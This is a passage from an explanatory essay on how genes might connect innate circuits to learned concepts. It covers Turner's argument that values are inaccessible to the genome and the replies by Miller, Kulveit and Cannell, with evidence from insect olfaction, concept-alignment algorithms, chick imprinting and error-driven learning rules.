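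The objection doesn't account for the difference between a retina and a learned concept. A growth rule that builds a good retina in a parent will usually build a good one in the child, because the parts have the same roles in both. A connection to the neurons that represent a particular person doesn't carry over like this. One commenter compared the blink reflex, which babies have at birth, with the fear of death in the abstract, which they don't. Genes may contribute to both, but the fear of death requires a much longer developmental process that includes experience.

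Miller's main evidence was that values are heritable. He cited a 2015 analysis of twin studies that covered 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 0.49. He also listed studies that found mild to moderate heritability for a wide range of values. One of shard theory's developers replied that he too expects genes to explain about half of the variation in values, and that the theory concerns how genes influence values.

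Several examples in the discussion show how a trait can be heritable without genes building a detector for it. Playing basketball may be heritable largely because height is. Turner pointed out that mathematical ability also seems heritable, although our ancestors had little need for it, and suggested that genes affect how certain brain areas learn. Byrnes gave the example of someone who likes a brand of chocolate, a river, a neighbour and 5,000 other things. There can't be a gene for each, but genes for taste could affect how much the person likes chocolate. Heritable values are good evidence that genes play some role, but they don't show that genes can locate a concept.

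Miller's argument from instinct is harder to answer. Animals of many species respond appropriately to predators, mates, offspring and kin, and biologists have learned a great deal by asking what each response evolved to do. Miller concluded that the details of brain development can't restrict evolution much. He attributed doubts that genes could encode a fear of death to a failure of imagination.

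Turner replied that evolution clearly did select for such behaviour, and that the dispute is over which circuits produce it. He imagined a dangerous current that frogs can learn to recognise but that no simple sensory cue reveals. Evolution might be unable to make frogs fear it. Biologists would see the dangers that frogs do avoid and never notice that this fear was missing. So a long list of successful instincts doesn't prove that the genome can point to every useful concept. The same problem makes Turner's claim hard to test by watching behaviour.

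Many of the instincts Miller has in mind don't need a learned concept. An animal that flees looming shadows and stays away from heights and rotten food avoids many causes of death, even if it has no concept of death.

### Older bodily signals

Jan Kulveit, who reviewed Turner's post, accepted that it had been influential but thought it had confused many people. Long before the cortex evolved, animals had circuits for finding food, escaping danger and reproducing. Kulveit argues that evolution could connect the cortex to these older circuits through *interoception*, the sense of the body's internal state, so it didn't have to search the cortex for the right concepts. The cortex learns to predict bodily signals such as hunger and fear, so many of its concepts become linked to those signals as they form. His example is that merely thinking of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set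 off the body's fear response.

Bodily signals do arrive at predictable places. The vagus nerve carries information from the internal organs to the brainstem. The cell bodies of its sensory neurons are intermingled, but their axons form a map of the organs when they enter the brainstem, according to Harvard Medicine. Genes could therefore connect a circuit to signals from the stomach or heart much as they connect one to signals from the eye.

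Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older circuits, but he asked what evidence there was that they give genes access to abstract concepts. He also didn't see how bodily signals would help to explain love for one's family. The question is fair, because bodily signals carry little information about their cause. A racing heart can accompany a sister's accident, a job interview or a flight of stairs. In Kulveit's own example, the person has to learn what a weapon is before the thought of one can cause fear.

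In Kulveit's account, the older circuit can stay fixed while the cortex learns which thoughts should activate it. This weakens the premise that genes have no other way to connect to a concept, but not the premise about addresses. Kulveit was unsure whether to call this arrangement direct or indirect access.

### What "inaccessible" means

Much of the disagreement comes from the strength of Turner's wording. His title says that values and biases "are inaccessible", and he calls the task "intractable" in the post. Another reader complained that people might disagree about whether a method is roundabout or counts as direct specification. Turner replied that a reliable result isn't enough to make the specification direct. For example, nearly everyone develops edge-detecting neurons in the first visual area, but he thinks these neurons learn to detect edges from visual experience.

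The strong claim is that no genome could build a circuit that detects a learned concept. Nobody has proved this, and Turner didn't defend it when pressed. He accepted that some very complicated genome might build one, but thought it unlikely. A genome could point to a learned concept if the right neurons carried a chemical label, and perhaps also if single neurons were arranged in the same order in everyone, but nobody has found either for concepts of individual people or things.

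The weaker claim is that genes have no simple, direct pointer to a learned concept. The evidence supports this well for individual people and things, but much less well for broad categories whose brain regions have predictable positions, such as faces and places. For abstract concepts such as death and status, the strength of the evidence is somewhere in between, because researchers disagree about how much the encoding varies from person to person and have recorded far fewer single neurons that might represent these concepts.

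## What a fixed connection can still read from a learned code

Genes can't specify which neurons will fire for the sister, but some properties of a code, such as the total amount of activity and the similarity between two patterns, are the same whichever neurons carry it. An innate circuit might use either property. It might also start with no useful connections to the learned code and form them later, when an innate reaction to some sight, sound or smell coincides with activity in the right neurons.

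### Adding up a whole region

The simplest readout gives every neuron in a region the same weight. If each weight is 1, the readout's sum is the total activity, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, which stays the same when two neurons exchange roles. In the example of Anna and Ben, the sister's code and the brother's code each add up to 2 in both brains. The sum matches between people because it doesn't depend on which neurons are active, but for the same reason it can't distinguish the sister from the brother.

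Insects seem to have readouts of this kind. In *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (2020), Mittal, Gupta and colleagues analysed recordings of a locust neuron that collects signals from many Kenyon cells, the mushroom-body neurons with largely random inputs. A locust has one such neuron on each side of its brain, so they could compare the same neuron in six animals. Its responses to three substances, each at two strengths, had an average correlation of 0.66 between locusts.

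The team then simulated the circuit with numbers from the fruit fly. The input neurons responded to an odour the same way in every simulated fly, but their connections to the 2,000 Kenyon cells were random. About a tenth of the Kenyon cells fired for any one odour, and an output neuron added up the activity of 1,000 cells. Across 100 odours, the responses of Kenyon cells at the same position in different flies were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on average). The output neurons' responses correlated at 0.98, although the simulated flies had learned nothing.

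The random differences between Kenyon cells average out when the cells' activity is summed. In any fly, an odour that excites many input neurons strongly will push more Kenyon cells over their threshold than a weak odour will. But when the researchers gave a second odour the same firing rates as the first and assigned them to different input neurons, the agreement between flies disappeared. In the model, the total reflects how strongly an odour drives the system and provides little information about which odour it is.

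The locust recordings fit this. For each pair of odours and pair of animals, Mittal and colleagues scored agreement as

(D₂ − D₁) / (D₂ + D₁)

where D₁ is the squared difference between the two animals' responses to the same odour, and D₂ is the squared difference between their responses to different odours. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The average was 0.34 when the two odours differed in strength and only 0.17 when they had the same strength.

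Schaffer's model of the piriform cortex seemed to show that readouts in two brains agree only after both have learned the same odour. Mittal and colleagues reran his team's code and traced this result mainly to a step that adjusted each readout's weights to average zero. The positive and negative weights then cancel out the total activity and leave only the pattern, which differs between brains. Without that step, untrained readouts agreed well.

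Pooling works only if enough neurons are active. In the fly model, agreement rose steeply until 200 to 300 of the 2,000 Kenyon cells responded to an odour, then levelled off. In real flies, blocking a neuron that keeps most Kenyon cells quiet made the total response more similar from fly to fly. A human face region has tens of millions of neurons, so a shortage of neurons is unlikely to limit pooling there.

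An axon that branched widely through the right face region could therefore signal that a face is probably in view. Bodies and written characters would sometimes trigger it too, and it would work poorly in people whose face region is not in the usual place. If familiar people activate more neurons in the medial temporal lobe than strangers do, a pooled signal from there might distinguish the two groups, but it still couldn't distinguish the sister from the brother.

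### Searching by similarities

A concept's similarities to other concepts might identify it even if we can't predict which neurons encode it. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, tested whether similarities alone are enough. They imagine two people, Joan and John, who both have a concept of mushrooms but know different things about them. Their algorithm, ABSURDIST, receives a table of distances between Joan's concepts and another for John's, with the concepts unlabeled.

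The algorithm has a unit for every possible pairing of one of Joan's concepts, q, with one of John's, x. The unit's activity, C, starts near 0.5 and can range from 0 to 1. When both people have N concepts, the support for a pairing is

R(q, x) = Σ e^(−|D(q, r) − D(x, y)|) × C(r, y) / (N − 1)

where D is the distance between two concepts in the same person, and the sum covers every pairing of another of Joan's concepts, r, with another of John's, y. Suppose Joan's "mushroom" is 7 units from her "spore", and John's x is 7 units from his y. This supports pairing "mushroom" with x, and the support grows as the algorithm becomes surer that "spore" goes with y. Rival pairings that involve q or x count against it. After 4,000 rounds, every pairing with an activity above 0.55 counts as a match.

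Goldstone and Rogosky tried this on random points in a plane and a slightly displaced copy of them. With 0.3% noise, the algorithm matched all the points correctly less than half the time when there were three, 74% of the time when there were five, and 92% of the time when there were fifteen. More points make the task easier because each one has more distances to identify it. With 0.6% noise, the success rate for fifteen points fell to 17%, still far above the odds of guessing all fifteen correctly (about one in 1.3 trillion). These distortions are tiny compared with the differences between the tables of distances from two people's brains.

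Real concepts also get easier to match as their number grows. *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems* (Roads and Love, 2019) compared words, arranged by how they occur together in web text, with objects, arranged by how they occur together in photographs. The researchers generated thousands of ways to pair the words with the objects, some mostly right and others mostly wrong, and measured how well the similarities among the words fit those among the objects under each pairing. The correlation between a pairing's accuracy and its fit was only 0.16 for 10 concepts, but rose to 0.67 for 30, 0.96 for 100 and 0.98 for 300.

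Roads and Love didn't search for the best pairing, so these are not success rates. They showed that the information is there, but left open how to find the right pairing among all the possible ones. For 300 concepts there are 300! pairings, a number with 615 digits. The pairing that fits best can also be wrong. Swapping two concepts of the same kind, such as pear and apple, worsened the fit by an average of 0.16%, while swapping concepts of different kinds, such as pear and violin, worsened it by 1.31%. A search by similarities is therefore most likely to mix up concepts of the same kind, such as sister and brother.

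*Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* reports a similar limit. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compares how people judge materials by eye with how they describe them in words, using a newer matching method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. The method looks for the matching Γ that minimises

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

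where D and D′ are the two tables of distances and Γ_ik is how much of item i the method assigns to item k. The two sets of judgments matched in their broad categories but not item by item. (*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) applies the same method to artificial networks and human judgments of objects.)

For a brain to run such a search on itself, the genome would have to supply one of the two tables. A table for 300 concepts would be easy to store, since its 44,850 similarities, at eight bits each, would take up less than 0.01% of the genome's capacity. The computation would be much harder, because ABSURDIST would need 90,000 matching units for 300 concepts and about 8 billion comparisons in each of its 4,000 rounds.

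Some mechanism would also have to measure the distances between the person's own concepts. It would have to hold the pattern for a dog while the pattern for a cat becomes active, compare the two, and do the same for every other pair. Goldstone and Rogosky say that their algorithm would not normally be inside either of the two systems it compares. It shows what an outside observer could work out from both tables, and nobody has found a brain circuit that does what that observer would do.

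The stored table would also have to suit everyone. It might include relations that hold in most human lives, such as the one between a mother and food, but people have different numbers of sisters and know different things about them. A small table could in principle be enough, since ABSURDIST found a pattern of three concepts inside a system of seven, but misleading matches come from small sets.

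A hint from outside the system makes the search much more reliable. In simulations with 0.6% noise, ABSURDIST got 31% of fifteen matches right without help. It was then given one correct match at the start. That match alone could have raised the score to at most 35.6%, but the improvement was far larger. An innate reaction to a sight or smell could provide such a hint, and may make the rest of the search unnecessary.

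### Crude detectors and imprinting

In reply to Turner, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, proposed a route he calls *proxy matching*, which depends on such hints. An innate circuit responds to a crude cue that usually accompanies the thing that matters. Neurons in a learning area come to respond to the thing itself, so they often fire at the same time as the innate circuit. If connections strengthen between neurons that fire together, the learned neurons can take over control of the behaviour. Cannell's example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick or duckling becomes attached to its mother.

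Chicks have broad innate preferences. *Imprintability of Newly Hatched Domestic Chicks on an Artificial Object* reports that they are strongly inclined to approach conspicuous moving objects. *Functional MRI of imprinting memory in awake newborn domestic chicks* adds the colour red, things that move by themselves and face-like patterns. McCabe (2019), *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, reports that the most attractive part of a stuffed hen is the arrangement of the eyes and mouth. But chicks that have never seen another animal will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

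Learning makes the attachment far more specific. *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reports that after four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks preferred it to another that looked much the same. The detector that led them to recognise this individual can't tell a hen from a polecat. Chicks without the IMM, a small part of the forebrain, could not learn to recognise the individual fowl. When researchers damaged the IMM, chicks lost their learned preferences for coloured boxes, but their preference for a jungle fowl partly survived, so the innate attraction must depend on other parts of the brain.

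A network model that McCabe describes shows how a learned concept can control behaviour even when its location in the brain isn't predictable. The model has three layers, which analyse features, recognise objects and control approach. The modules in the recognition layer are interchangeable at first, and their activity fluctuates at random. When a chick's mother appears, whichever recognition module is most active "captures" her features, because connections between active modules strengthen. The same process links that module to approach. Another chick could store its mother in a different module and follow her just as well. A direct path from the feature layer to the approach layer lets the innate preferences work from the start.

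Chicks make the errors one would expect from a crude detector. Fifteen minutes with a rotating, brightly lit red box or blue cylinder is enough to give a chick a preference for it that lasts at least two days. *Stability and individual variability of social attachment in imprinting* mentions chicks that imprinted on plastic cylinders and computer screens. Imprinting normally happens in the first few days after hatching, when the nearest large moving thing is nearly always the mother, but a chick that meets something else in that period becomes attached to that instead.

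The attachment can still change after imprinting. Chicks that had imprinted on a green ball came to prefer a blue one after long exposure to it, though in later experiments chicks tended to return to their first attachment. The memory is also unstable at first. The number of IMM neurons that responded to the training object rose, fell and rose again within a day. Chicks that could not sleep properly in the hours after training showed no sign of having imprinted.

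If the right IMM is intact, within about a day the memory no longer depends on the IMM at all, and researchers don't know where the other copy is. A connection that became fixed at the moment of learning could easily stop carrying information about the mother.

A similar mechanism may help animals to recognise their siblings. McCabe describes experiments in which Japanese quail, when choosing partners, preferred first cousins over the birds they had grown up with. Chickens also prefer partners that look slightly different from their early companions, but not if researchers damage the IMM soon after hatching. In these cases the genes need only make early familiarity affect later mate choice, without identifying a sister. Cannell suggests that people come to avoid incest in a similar way, which would explain why the avoidance can fail between siblings who grew up apart.

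Turner was not persuaded that proxy matching solves his problem. He pointed out that imprinting relies on things the chick can see directly, so the mother was never inaccessible in his sense. This is true of the innate detector but less true of the result, since the chick's later behaviour depends on a learned memory of one individual. His more serious objection was that he could not think of a plausible crude signal that would reliably pick out a concept such as being cheated.

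### Connections that learn from an innate signal

A readout that keeps learning doesn't need a sensitive period. Suppose an innate circuit produces a signal, s, which is 1 when something important happens and 0 otherwise. A simple learning rule changes the readout's weights by

Δw = η(s − w·x)x

Here x is the list of the neurons' activities, w is the list of their weights, and w·x is the weighted sum. The term in brackets is the error, the difference between the innate signal and the readout's sum. Each weight changes in proportion to this error and to its own neuron's activity, and η sets the speed of learning.

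In the earlier example of two brains with two neurons each, the code for a dog was (1, 0) in brain A and (0, 1) in brain B. Suppose both readouts start with weights of zero, η is 1, and a dog appears once while s is 1, perhaps because it barks loudly. The sum is 0 at first, so the error is 1, and the weights change by each brain's pattern for the dog. Brain A ends up with weights (1, 0) and brain B with (0, 1).

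| Readout | Weights | Sum for dog | Sum for cat | Sum for hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain A after learning | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Brain B after learning | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The two brains now react alike, although they have no useful weights in common. After this one lesson, the sum for anything else is its similarity to the dog, which is the same in both brains. Each further lesson also adds a multiple of some pattern to the weights, so two brains with the same representational geometry and the same lessons will always give the same sums if both start with weights of zero. Real people's geometries match only roughly, so their readouts would too.

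The rule can also train a readout to separate similar things. If dogs keep appearing with s = 1 and cats with s = 0, the weights approach (1, −4/3) in brain A and (4/3, 1) in brain B. Both readouts then give 1 for the dog and 0 for the cat.

There is good evidence that animals can attach a meaning to arbitrary neurons in this way. Choi and colleagues activated piriform neurons chosen without regard to what they encoded, and mice learned to respond to that activity with approach or avoidance. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives such learning a central role in human social life and suggests that some of it happens in the amygdala.

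A readout that keeps learning can cope with a drifting code. Suppose brain A's code changes over several weeks until it matches brain B's. The old weights (1, 0) now give 0 for the dog. One more lesson with a dog changes them to (1, 1), which gives the correct sum for the dog but −1 for the hammer, because the first weight is left over from the old code. If a hammer then appears with s = 0, the error is 1, and the weights become (0, 1), which give the correct sums for all three things.

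So the readout has to keep learning, both from things that trigger the signal and from things that don't, fast enough to keep up with the drift. In the mouse piriform cortex, a fixed readout became nearly useless within a month. A readout for something the animal encounters once a year would need a more stable code or some other way to refresh its weights.

After learning, the readout can respond when the innate detector can't. Concept cells fire even when a person only thinks of something, so a readout connected to them could react to the thought of a dog. But the rule as written would soon erase this response. Thinking of a dog while s is 0 produces an error of −1, and with η = 1 a single such thought would return brain A's weights to zero. Learning therefore has to slow down or stop while a person is thinking about something that isn't present.

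Byrnes builds on this idea to explain how people might react to one another's feelings. In his sketch, a readout learns which patterns in the cortex go with the person's own bodily arousal, but only while the person is attending to their body. When an innate detector registers another person, attention briefly moves away from the body and η falls to zero. The patterns for feelings may then reflect how the other person seems to feel, and the readout responds to them without unlearning anything. Byrnes cites evidence for several parts of the circuit, but nobody has shown that the whole circuit exists.

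A reader of Byrnes's account objected that the signal trains every active neuron, including the wrong ones. If a spider drops onto an exercise bike, the rule may also strengthen the connections from neurons that respond to the bike. Byrnes agreed but expects the effect to be weak, because attention goes mainly to the spider and later encounters with harmless bikes would reverse it.

The rule cannot correct for a missing or misleading signal, because it trains the readout to predict s, whatever s tracks. If the innate signal is equally strong for the sister, the brother and an unrelated child who grew up in the same house, the readout will learn to respond to all three. For some of the thoughts on Turner's list, such as whether a situation is real or fictional, it is hard to name any sight, sound or bodily change that could supply the signal.
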